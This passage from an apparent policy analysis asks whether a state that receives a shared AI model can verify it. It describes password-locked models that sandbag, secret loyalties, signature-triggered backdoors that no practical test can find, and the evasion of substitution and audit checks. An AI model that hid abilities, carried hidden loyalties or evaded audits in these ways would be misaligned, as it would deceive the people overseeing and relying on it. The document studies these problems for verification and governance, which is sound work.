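Lotus Notes, an American email program, had a weakness that its seller disclosed but many users did not know about. In the mid-1990s, US rules largely limited exported software to 40-bit encryption keys, which customers no longer trusted. Lotus, which belonged to IBM, negotiated a compromise in which the export version of January 1996 used 64-bit keys but gave the US government a way to recover 24 of the bits. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) explains that this left officials only 40 bits to crack.

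Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so anyone other than the US government who wanted to read a message had to search 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys as it did. The new version protected a foreign ministry from criminals much better than a 40-bit product would, but it gave no more protection from the US government. American customers had 64-bit keys without the exception.

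Lotus announced the arrangement at a security conference the same month. It also circulated a technical explanation, *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, which Kaufman posted to a mailing list for cryptographers. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, publicly called the deal a short-term solution that the company did not consider right in the long run.

Many of the users did not hear the news. In November 1997, nearly two years after the announcement, *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, 1997) reported that Sweden's 349 members of parliament, 15,000 employees of its tax agency and staff in its defence department all used Notes. Most Swedish users thought it was more secure than it was. A could likewise mention a limitation in a technical document, count on B's ministers not to read it, and say truthfully that it had disclosed the limitation.

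### Cipher machines and AI models

In both cases the United States gained the ability to read messages but still had to intercept them. A disloyal model running on B's own machines might have trouble sending secrets to A, because B could cut it off from outside networks. But unlike a cipher machine, it could influence what B's officials wrote.

The NSA's mathematicians could also predict how a rigged machine would behave, while A would be much less sure how a secretly loyal model would behave. Lamerton and Roger's models failed to act on their loyalties in about 30% of cases, and a general loyalty would leave more to the model's judgment. One blatant mistake in front of B's officials might reveal the loyalty.

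If B did discover the loyalty, it would have fewer options than Crypto's customers, who could buy from a competitor or develop their own ciphers. Several stayed with Crypto anyway. Without a frontier programme, B might have to keep using a model it no longer trusted, at least for work where it had nothing comparable.

However, B would still have the file and could examine it again whenever researchers developed a better detection method. The tools for finding backdoors improved considerably between 2024 and 2026. To keep a loyalty secret for decades, as the CIA did with Crypto, A would have to hide it from methods that do not exist yet.

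## What a recipient can and cannot verify

Suppose that state A has delivered its model, and state B's prime minister wants to tell parliament that the country received the real thing. That statement combines four claims:

1. The model performs as well as A says it does.
2. The model that answers B's requests is the one B tested.
3. A is not holding back anything better.
4. The model has no hidden behaviour, and nobody outside B can control it.

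B needs different evidence for each claim. A model could pass every test B sets and still be a year behind the one A's agencies use. B's options also depend on whether it holds the weights or only has hosted access.

### Measuring performance

B can start with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score is an estimate, because a model may do slightly better on one set of questions than on another of equal difficulty. B has to ask enough questions to tell whether a gap in scores is real or due to luck.

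Suppose A's own model answers 80% of such questions correctly and B suspects that its copy manages only 77%. B wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a gap where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). To achieve both, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The figure 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. Each model must therefore answer

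n = 2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900 questions.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples this number. B could tell 80% from 70% with about 290 questions per model, but it would need more than 25,000 to tell 80% from 79%. It would also need a separate set of questions for each subject it wanted to check, such as chemistry or network defence. B would need fewer questions if it put the same ones to both models. If exactly one model was right on 10% of the questions, and both were right or both wrong on the rest, about 870 would be enough. But A would have to let B question the model that A's own agencies use.

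Crude substitutions are easy to catch. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, while the supposedly identical model scored about 37% through the three resellers tested. A recipient could detect a gap that large with a few dozen questions.

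A change to a model could be too small for any realistic test to detect. Providers can save money by compressing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that compression lowered a Llama model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, from 78.17% to 77.84%. Confirming that difference would take about 250,000 separate questions per model, and MMLU has only about 14,000. B might not care about losing a third of a percentage point, but several such losses would add up.

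A host can also cheat. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises known benchmark questions, sends them to the full model, and answers other requests with a cheaper one. B could write its own questions and mix them with ordinary requests, but A would see each question the first time B used it and could recognise it later. If B held the weights, it could test the model on its own machines and reuse the same questions for years.

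### Models that underperform when tested

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) treats every test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users often keep finding new abilities for months after release. A developer can also hide abilities on purpose. The paper describes a model whose strongest abilities stay locked until someone enters a password.

A state could hide a forbidden model from inspectors by locking its abilities behind a password, and A could use the same method against B. A could give B the same file that its own agencies use but tell only the agencies the password. B's engineers could compare the two files, find them identical, and still get worse answers than the agencies do.

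B might be able to break the lock by training the model further. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that a few good examples of correct work were often enough to restore locked abilities. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this idea in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to tell them apart from honest ones. Questioning did not expose the underperforming models, because they imitated weaker models convincingly. Training them on a single correct example restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that anyone had locked the model.

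B might not need that proof as long as it got the abilities. But it would need correct examples to train on, and it would have few for problems its own experts could not solve. Harack and colleagues also warn that a thorough lock might leave no trace of the ability for further training to strengthen. They suggest training small models with the developer's algorithm on known data, then estimating how good the full model should be. To do this, B would need A's training code, which is among the things A guards most closely.

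If B asked to test the model that A's agencies use, A would be tempted to do the opposite and make that model underperform in front of B's testers, so that B's weaker copy looked just as good.

### Checking that the model has not changed

If B holds the weights, it can easily check that the model has not changed since B tested it. During testing, B records a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number in the file. B then recomputes the hash whenever it loads the file and compares it with the recorded one. But even if B's hash matches one that A has published, this does not show that A's agencies use the same file, because A could publish the hash of a version it made for B.

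With hosted access, B sees only text. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a way to compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to offer, which they called model equality testing. Cai and colleagues explain how it works. The tester sends the same prompts to both and collects many answers. To measure how similar two answers are, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. The test then combines three averages:

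difference = (similarity of two answers from the service) + (similarity of two answers from the copy) − 2 × (similarity of one answer from each).

If the service runs the claimed model, its answers resemble the copy's as much as they resemble each other, and the measured difference is close to zero. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

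*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found a mismatch in 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Compression or different software can change a model's answers, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the company cheated.

Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a provider substituted a compressed model for 20% of requests. Asking a model who made it was even less useful, because a provider can instruct the model to give a false name. The probabilities a model assigns to each token were more revealing, but few providers disclose them in full. The researchers concluded that no software-only method could reliably catch a determined provider.

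Newer tests can detect smaller substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, such as how much randomness the provider allows, then counts the answers that remain very unusual. An audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in the company's experiments. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

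In another setting, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer. The test never detected it at a substitution rate of 10%, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. A would probably choose this kind of substitute, since it would already have the older model and could serve it itself.

B would also lack a trusted copy of A's model to compare the service with. B could instead record a fingerprint of the service during the official tests and check it again later. *One Token Is Enough* builds such fingerprints from a model's one-token answers to trivial questions. If the fingerprint changed, B would know that something was different, but not why. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's ordinary operations can change how a model behaves while its name stays the same.

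Zhang and colleagues ran a fingerprint test on 24 models sold by the three resellers, counting each reseller's version separately, and 11 failed. They treat a fingerprint that matches another model as supporting evidence of substitution rather than proof. They also warn that a service that passes the test may later run a different model.

### Evidence from the hardware

Attestation would give B more direct evidence of which model is running, because the hardware itself produces cryptographic evidence of the software or model loaded on it. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. B checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the model it tested.

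The performance loss from this is now fairly small. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output on one Nvidia H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, and about 15% when it handled one at a time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of 1–3% on newer chips with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology is practical.

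The bigger problem is that the machines are in A's data centre, where A's technicians have physical access to them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which researchers placed a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Current chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and both attacks exploit this to extract secrets. An attacker who obtained the signing keys could forge an attestation. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a thorough hardware fix.

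Attestation also has gaps in systems with many chips, which the largest models need. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer renting part of a group of Blackwell chips cannot yet get attested evidence about the software and routing tables that manage the connections between the chips. B would also have to trust the chip manufacturer, which A's government might be able to compel, so attestation would protect B better against a dishonest company than against a dishonest state.

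### Mathematical proofs of what a model computed

With a cryptographic proof of inference, B would not need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. The provider then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced the answer, and B can check the proof without having the weights.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are fast because they do low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. A proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. An early system, zkLLM, took more than 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens.

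Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token computation by a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one chip. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that length. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which handles a Llama model with about 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proofs cost 70 to 95 times as much as ordinary use.

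B could demand proofs for only a random sample of answers, chosen after A had given them. If A secretly used a weaker model for 1% of requests, 300 demands would give B a 95% chance of picking at least one answer that A could not prove. Those proofs would cost about $19 at Sable's price, though they would cost more for a frontier model. A might blame a technical fault for one missing proof, but that excuse would become less believable if it kept happening.

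Both systems have limits that matter to B. Sable's proofs leak a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but each proof checks only one token by default and does not check the random sampling normally used to generate text. Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, so A would have to serve B a slightly different model from the one A's agencies use. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time.

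Other schemes require less computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all of the model's intermediate values and reveal only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, B would see only part of the calculation.

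*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) notes that a valid proof shows only that some committed weights produced the answer, not that they belong to the promised model. B would have to run its performance tests on the same weights that A committed to, and would still not know whether A had better ones.

### Whether A is holding something back

Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Even if A showed B every model on its official list, B would still not know whether A had others.

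Harack and colleagues describe two ways for a state to show that it has shared everything it promised. It can show that all relevant work happens in a limited number of places, and that the sharing arrangement covers all of them. Or it can supply several independent kinds of evidence, such as staff interviews and computer records, which are harder to falsify consistently than a single kind. They acknowledge that complete disclosure may sometimes be impossible to verify.

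B's most promising approach is to count chips, because a state can hide a file much more easily than a data centre. The more of A's computing power B can account for, the less A has left for secret training. Suppose A has 2 million AI chips and B can verify what 97% of them are doing, leaving 60,000 unaccounted for. If training the next frontier model takes 100,000 chips for three months, A could still train it secretly in five months.

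The real margin could be even smaller. Instead of training a new model from scratch, A could take the one it shared and train it further for its own agencies. Better training methods would let A do more with the same chips. A might also have made chips that B doesn't know about.

To do this accounting, B would need to oversee A's computing, including the data centres that A's armed forces and intelligence agencies use. A would fear that B's inspectors might learn where those sites were and what they were used for. Harack and colleagues propose installing special monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate facility, checked by both sides, that could test sensitive material without revealing it. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could within about five years if they made a serious effort.

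Oversight would require A to grant much more access than handing over a file does. A and B would also need to agree on what counts as holding back, since A's developers will always have a newer model in training or in safety tests. Without oversight, B would have to rely on spies, defectors and whatever A's companies announced. These sources might reveal a hidden model, but if they didn't, that would be little proof that none existed.

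### Searching for hidden behaviour

Random testing can find a hidden behaviour that is rare but not tied to a secret trigger. If the behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 5%, B needs about 3 ÷ p tests, or about 3 million for a behaviour that appears on one input in a million.

At one cent per test, this would cost $30,000, which a government could easily afford. But if B's ministries sent ten million requests a day, a behaviour that rare would still appear about ten times daily. The calculation also assumes that B's tests resemble its real work and that B would recognise the behaviour when it appeared. Neither assumption is certain. In the 2026 secret-loyalty experiments, auditors rarely found a loyalty even when they knew whom it favoured.

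B can't realistically find a secret trigger by random testing. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. B would need about 3,200 years to try them all at a billion tests a second.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors can escape any test B might try, however clever. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

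One result shows that a trainer can hide behavior in any classifier from testers who can run the model but not look inside it. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The trainer adds a step that looks for a valid signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of the applicant's income. If the signature is there, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. A tester without the secret key could not find even one input on which the altered model behaved differently from the original, unless the tester could forge a signature. Cryptographers commonly assume that forgery is practically impossible, and much of internet security depends on that assumption.

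The other result is more worrying for a state that holds the weights, because it covers testers who can see the whole model and its training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which the trainer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. A dishonest trainer can replace the random weights with ones that contain a hidden pattern. For one such type of network, detecting the replacement would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

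This second proof means that B cannot count on inspection to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, so it does not show that A could hide a backdoor in such a model from everyone who examined its weights. B could sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. For example, if the trigger depended on exact wording, B could have another model rephrase every request before A's model received it. Rephrasing would not disable a secret loyalty that responded to the subject of a request.

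### What audits have found

Auditors have found some hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, even by exploiting that system's mistakes. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about the goal. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. Some used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to pick out recognisable concepts in its activity. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the goal.

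This suggests that B would be more likely to find a hidden goal with the weights than with hosted access. But B would not normally have the training data, which the three successful teams had. A state might also spend years making the goal hard to find, which the researchers had not done.

Results for interpretability were more mixed in a larger set of trials. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model does not admit to when asked. One of these behaviours is loyalty to a country. An automated auditor did best with tools that helped it ask more varied questions, and gained less from tools for looking inside the models. Models were harder to audit when their makers had trained them more thoroughly to deny the behaviour.

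IAPS lists four defences against tampering: securing the developer's computers, checking the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring it in use. It considers all four significantly underdeveloped. A mostly controls the first two. B could audit the model, monitor its work and block anything suspicious, even without being certain that the model was honest. Monitoring would work best for tasks whose results B could check, such as writing software, which a second model could examine for security holes.

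### Checking for outside control

With hosted access, A can switch the model off or change it, so B doesn't need to investigate whether A has that power. If B holds the weights, it can disconnect its machines from outside networks and see whether the model keeps working.

A successful trial would not rule out a switch that responded to a date or a secret message. The switch might also be in the chips, so Harack and colleagues suggest that a state receiving AI chips may need controls on the supply chain to be sure nobody has tampered with them. They cite a precedent from nuclear weapons. When the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, Pakistan worried that the American technology might let Washington stop it from using its weapons. At the time, neither country had a way to determine whether it would.

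### The four claims compared

| Claim | Methods with hosted access | Methods with the weights | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs as stated | Secret test questions mixed with ordinary requests | Private tests, and further training to unlock hidden abilities | Small gaps, and abilities B has no examples to unlock |
| The model in use is the one tested | Statistical tests, fingerprints, attestation and proofs of inference | File hashes | Small or occasional substitutions when hosted; very little with the weights |
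| Nothing better is held back | Intelligence, and oversight of A's computing | The same | Large, unless A opens its data centres, and some even then |
| No hidden behaviour or outside control | Questioning and monitoring; A can always switch the model off | Audits of the model's internal workings, monitoring, offline trials and chip inspections | Secret triggers, subtle loyalties and tampered chips |

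## How unverifiable quality undermines trust in a sharing agreement

State B could run every available check and still not know whether state A had kept a better model for itself or hidden something in the one it sent. B also has to decide whether to sign the treaty before A has delivered anything. These doubts can prevent a deal that would benefit both states, even if A is honest.

### The argument step by step

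1. If B signs, it gives up its frontier programme, which is valuable and becomes harder to restart each year.
2. B cannot reliably tell genuine sharing from hollow compliance.
3. A leading state that plans to cheat will make the same promise as one that plans to keep its word.
4. B therefore has to treat A's promise as a gamble, worth less than genuine sharing.
5. If the gamble is worth less to B than its own programme, B will refuse to sign, whatever A intends.

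The argument holds even if every leading state is honest, as long as B thinks A might not be. An honest A cannot remove this suspicion by repeating its promise, because a dishonest A would repeat it too.

The conclusion could still be wrong. B might keep the ability to restart its programme, which would give A a reason to keep the agreement. An honest A might find a way to prove its honesty that a cheat would not copy. Or A might lose more by cheating than it gained.

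### How sure B has to be

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, genuine sharing is worth 10 to B, a degraded model is worth 2, and keeping its own programme instead of signing is worth 5. If B thinks A is sincere with probability p, signing is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average. This is at least 5 when p is at least 3/8, so B should sign if it thinks A is at least 37.5% likely to be sincere.

B needs much more confidence if hollow delivery means a model that A secretly controls, because such a model could leave B worse off than having no frontier AI at all. If it is worth −4 to B, the threshold rises to 9 ÷ 14, or about 64%. The general formula is

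threshold = (outside option − hollow delivery) ÷ (genuine sharing − hollow delivery).

The threshold also depends heavily on how good B's own programme is.

| Value of B's outside option | Threshold if B fears a degraded model | Threshold if B fears secret control |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 86% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | None: B gains either way | 36% |

The states with the best programmes are the hardest to persuade. They are also the ones whose restraint A wants most.

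Imperfect checks help if they work early enough. Suppose B has a 50% chance of discovering a degraded model while it can still restart its programme at full value. Hollow delivery is then worth 3.5 on average, halfway between 2 and 5, and the threshold falls from 37.5% to 23%. But if B discovers the degradation only in the fifth year, when a restarted programme would be worth 2, the check does not lower the threshold.

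These figures assume that B cares only about the average outcome. A government that would do almost anything to avoid foreign control of its ministries would want to be more than 64% certain.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, called his article on it probably the most important contribution to the economics of information.

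Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagines cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. If everyone could see the quality, owners could sell every car at a profit.

But only the owners know the quality, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. At a price of 1, the owners of cars better than 1 keep them. The cars on sale then have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of cars better than 0.75 also keep them, and the average car on sale is worth only 0.56 to buyers. At every price, the average car on sale is worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody buys a car.

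Doubt could drive out honest leading states in much the same way. Suppose the closure of B's programme is worth 8 to A. A would lose 6 from genuine sharing, mostly because its lead would shrink, and 1 from hollow sharing. If A shared genuinely and B closed its programme, A would gain 2 and B would gain 5. But B has doubts, so it offers only to halve its programme, which is worth 4 to A. An honest A would lose 2 by accepting, so it would refuse, while a dishonest A would still gain 3. B should then suspect any leader that accepts the smaller offer, and withdraw it.

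B's calculation is similar to that of a buyer in Akerlof's car market, with A's possible intentions taking the place of the range of cars. But A chooses what to deliver, whereas Akerlof's owners cannot change the quality of their cars. B may also be dealing with the only state that can offer what it wants, while Akerlof's market has many sellers. Akerlof's remedies, such as guarantees, brand names and licences, are harder to apply here. A guarantee is only useful if somebody can enforce it, and A and B may have no court that both accept.

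Akerlof counts the honest business that dishonesty prevents as one of its costs. If one leading state cheated a partner and the partner found out, other leading states would find it harder to make honest deals.

### Quality that the buyer never learns

A used-car buyer can at least learn about the car by driving it, so economists call it an experience good. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, before paying. Credence goods, a category Darby and Karni introduced in 1973, are hard to judge even after use.

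*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repairs as an example of a credence good. A customer whose engine is running again cannot tell whether it needed the new part he paid for, or whether the mechanic fitted one. Some economists also use the term for goods such as dolphin-friendly tuna, where the customer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it.

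A shared AI model combines these types. B's officials will soon learn how fast it is and whether it writes good software. But they might use it for years without learning whether A has a better model, or whether the shared one favours A in trade talks.

Expert customers are harder to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference, but it suggests another disadvantage to B of closing its programme, because the researchers who leave are the people best able to tell whether A's model is as good as it should be.

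According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, markets for credence goods can still work as long as either customers can verify which treatment they received or the seller is liable for inadequate treatment. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested this in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with 936 participants under 16 combinations of rules. Sellers learned whether each customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, but customers did not.

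Liability greatly affected how well the market worked, while verification had little or no effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often provided a cheap treatment that didn't work.

This suggests that B should not rely on its ability to identify the model it receives. If B knows it has last year's model but has no remedy, A can keep sending old ones. However, the experimenters enforced liability by making it impossible for sellers to provide an inadequate treatment, and no one could restrict A in that way. Customers in the experiment could also tell afterwards whether their problem was solved, but B often could not.

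### Why costly gestures may prove nothing

An honest A might try to prove itself with a costly signal, an action that a cheat would lose too much by taking. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether such signals could help the United States reassure adversaries who fear that powerful AI will let it threaten their survival.

In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war that would hurt both. If the rival waits, the leader gains overwhelming power and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

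A leader cannot show its good intentions just by spending a large sum, because an aggressive leader would be willing to match any sum that a restrained one would spend. Suppose war would cost either kind of leader 10. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 to prevent it, while an aggressive leader that expects to gain another 30 from dominating its rival later would spend up to 40. Costs that the leader will have to pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason.

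A leader can instead expose itself to a penalty for breaking its word, for example by making its promise in public. This does not reveal its intentions, but even an aggressive leader will keep its word if the penalty is larger than the gain. However, the gain from overwhelming power could be enormous, and the usual penalties might also shrink, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states may no longer be able to. Patell and Guest think it might work better for the leader to put down a deposit that it would forfeit if it broke its word, although the deposit would have to be very large.

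They also describe a type shift problem: a leader's intentions may change. A new government may take office, or the same people may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from war and 50 from domination. Even if it is certain that the leader is restrained today, it should wait rather than go to war only if the chance of a change is at most 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

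### What carries over to partners

B would respond to distrust by keeping its programme rather than starting a war, and most kinds of hollow delivery would hurt B less than domination would. The logic of costly signals still applies. With the figures used earlier, an honest A gains 2 from the treaty and a dishonest A gains 7, so a dishonest A could make any gesture that an honest A could and still come out ahead.

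Allies may be able to escape this problem when adversaries cannot, because A may want B to be strong. Suppose a well-equipped B is worth an extra 7 to an honest A, perhaps because the two states face the same enemy. Genuine sharing would then give A a payoff of 9, and a gesture that lowered A's payoff by 8 would deter a cheat but not an honest leader. B would have to understand A's motives well enough to know this.

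The power shift problem also applies to partners, even if A never gains overwhelming power. Signing the treaty weakens B because B's programme decays while A's continues.

Changing intentions could matter even more to a partner than to an adversary. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may need reassurance only until it catches up. B can't catch up because it has no programme, so it needs A's good faith to last. If a sincere government has a 10% chance each year of becoming permanently insincere, the chance that it is still sincere after five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is below the 64% B would require if it feared secret control.

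Policy can also change without a new government. The June 2026 demand that Anthropic obtain a licence came ten days after a presidential order that did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the other side is unsure what the leader can do and what it wants. Several modest measures together might then be enough to reassure it. If B thought A was 30% likely to be sincere and needed 37.5%, a gesture that deterred only some cheats might be enough.

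### A deal that the weaker state can enforce

The discussion so far has assumed that B cannot punish A after signing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers the case where B can, and argues that a sharing deal can enforce itself as long as the weaker state can resume the race.

Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge. In every round:

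1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces a discovery only some of the time. It can also cause an accident that harms both states.
2. The states see the results. If one has reached transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, the race is over. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.
3. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

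Each discovery brings a benefit in every round. A state keeps the whole benefit if it alone has the discovery, and the two states split it equally if both have it. After the race, the winner receives a reward in every round and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so its lead stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, the deal ends for good, and both states go back to doing whatever research suits them. Both states have fewer accidents under the deal, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research.

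Whether the deal holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because the laggard may give up or the leader may share to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause. If the everyday benefits are very large, no gap prevents a race.

The most interesting result of *The IAEA Solution* is that when the stakes of the breakthrough are high, a sharing deal may hold only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. In one worked case, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has a good enough chance of winning to keep racing. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Lower stakes do not necessarily help. If the cost of losing falls from 4 to 1 in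 the same case, the leader prefers not to share at any gap.

Sharing knowledge can also work where payments fail. A laggard that receives only money learns nothing, so it falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes. Eventually the leader could stop paying without causing a race. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing before the gap got that large. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier, and so on, until neither side had a reason to enter the agreement. This does not always happen, and Stafford and Trager also find cases where only payments work.

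### Imperfect monitoring

Two extensions of the model test whether the deal can hold despite secrecy. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would expose it. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because secret research is then not worth doing.

The other extension is more relevant to hollow compliance, because in it the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery. The leader therefore hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, and the deal ends if it misses a delivery. This works mainly when everyday discoveries are neither too rare nor too common, bring moderate benefits, and each have only a small chance of leading to the breakthrough. An honest leader could still run out of discoveries to share through bad luck, and the laggard could not tell this from cheating.

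Secrecy looks more dangerous in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI firms that agree to slow down. Each firm can see its rival's internal progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement.

### Whether this would save the treaty between A and B

Stafford and Trager show that a partner does not need perfect monitoring as long as it keeps some leverage. But the deal they analyze differs in important ways from the treaty between A and B.

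Their laggard may not know what the leader is keeping back, but it can always recognise a real discovery, so the leader cannot hand over a fake. With advanced AI, however, A could give B a secretly weakened or disloyal model on schedule, and B would have no reason to end the deal.

Stafford and Trager's laggard can also resume research at any time, at the normal cost and with everything it has learned. But B's threat to resume weakens each year as its programme decays, and neither weights nor hosted access would teach it how to train the next model. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access, alongside payments, as another way to compensate a laggard, but it would probably have the same weakness.

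Finally, their leader never promises parity. It shares older discoveries but keeps the breakthrough for itself, whereas A has promised B its most advanced systems.

Their results therefore support a different treaty, in which A teaches B how to build models somewhat behind A's own and B keeps the staff and chips to use that knowledge. Justen similarly suggests that China could initially halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke an agreement.

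Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft originally banned the spread of weapons without promising to share civilian technology. Many states without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added guarantees on civilian nuclear technology. Many of the recipients could still credibly threaten to build nuclear weapons. According to a 2004 United Nations report, at least 40 states had the industry and science to do so at fairly short notice.

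The evidence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is mixed. Some studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though joining the treaty seems to have made this less likely. It is also easier to tell whether a reactor generates electricity than whether an AI model is loyal.

### Reputation

A might deliver honestly to protect its reputation. If it cheated B and other partners found out, they might cancel their own deals. With the earlier figures, honest delivery costs A 6 and hollow delivery costs 1, so cheating saves it 5. If the trust A would lose through exposure is worth 20 to it, A should stay honest when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. If A becomes so powerful that this trust is worth only 8 to it, that threshold rises to 62.5%.

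Reputation can restrain A only if others are likely to discover cheating and A still needs their trust. It therefore protects B better against a public cut-off than against a hidden weakness.

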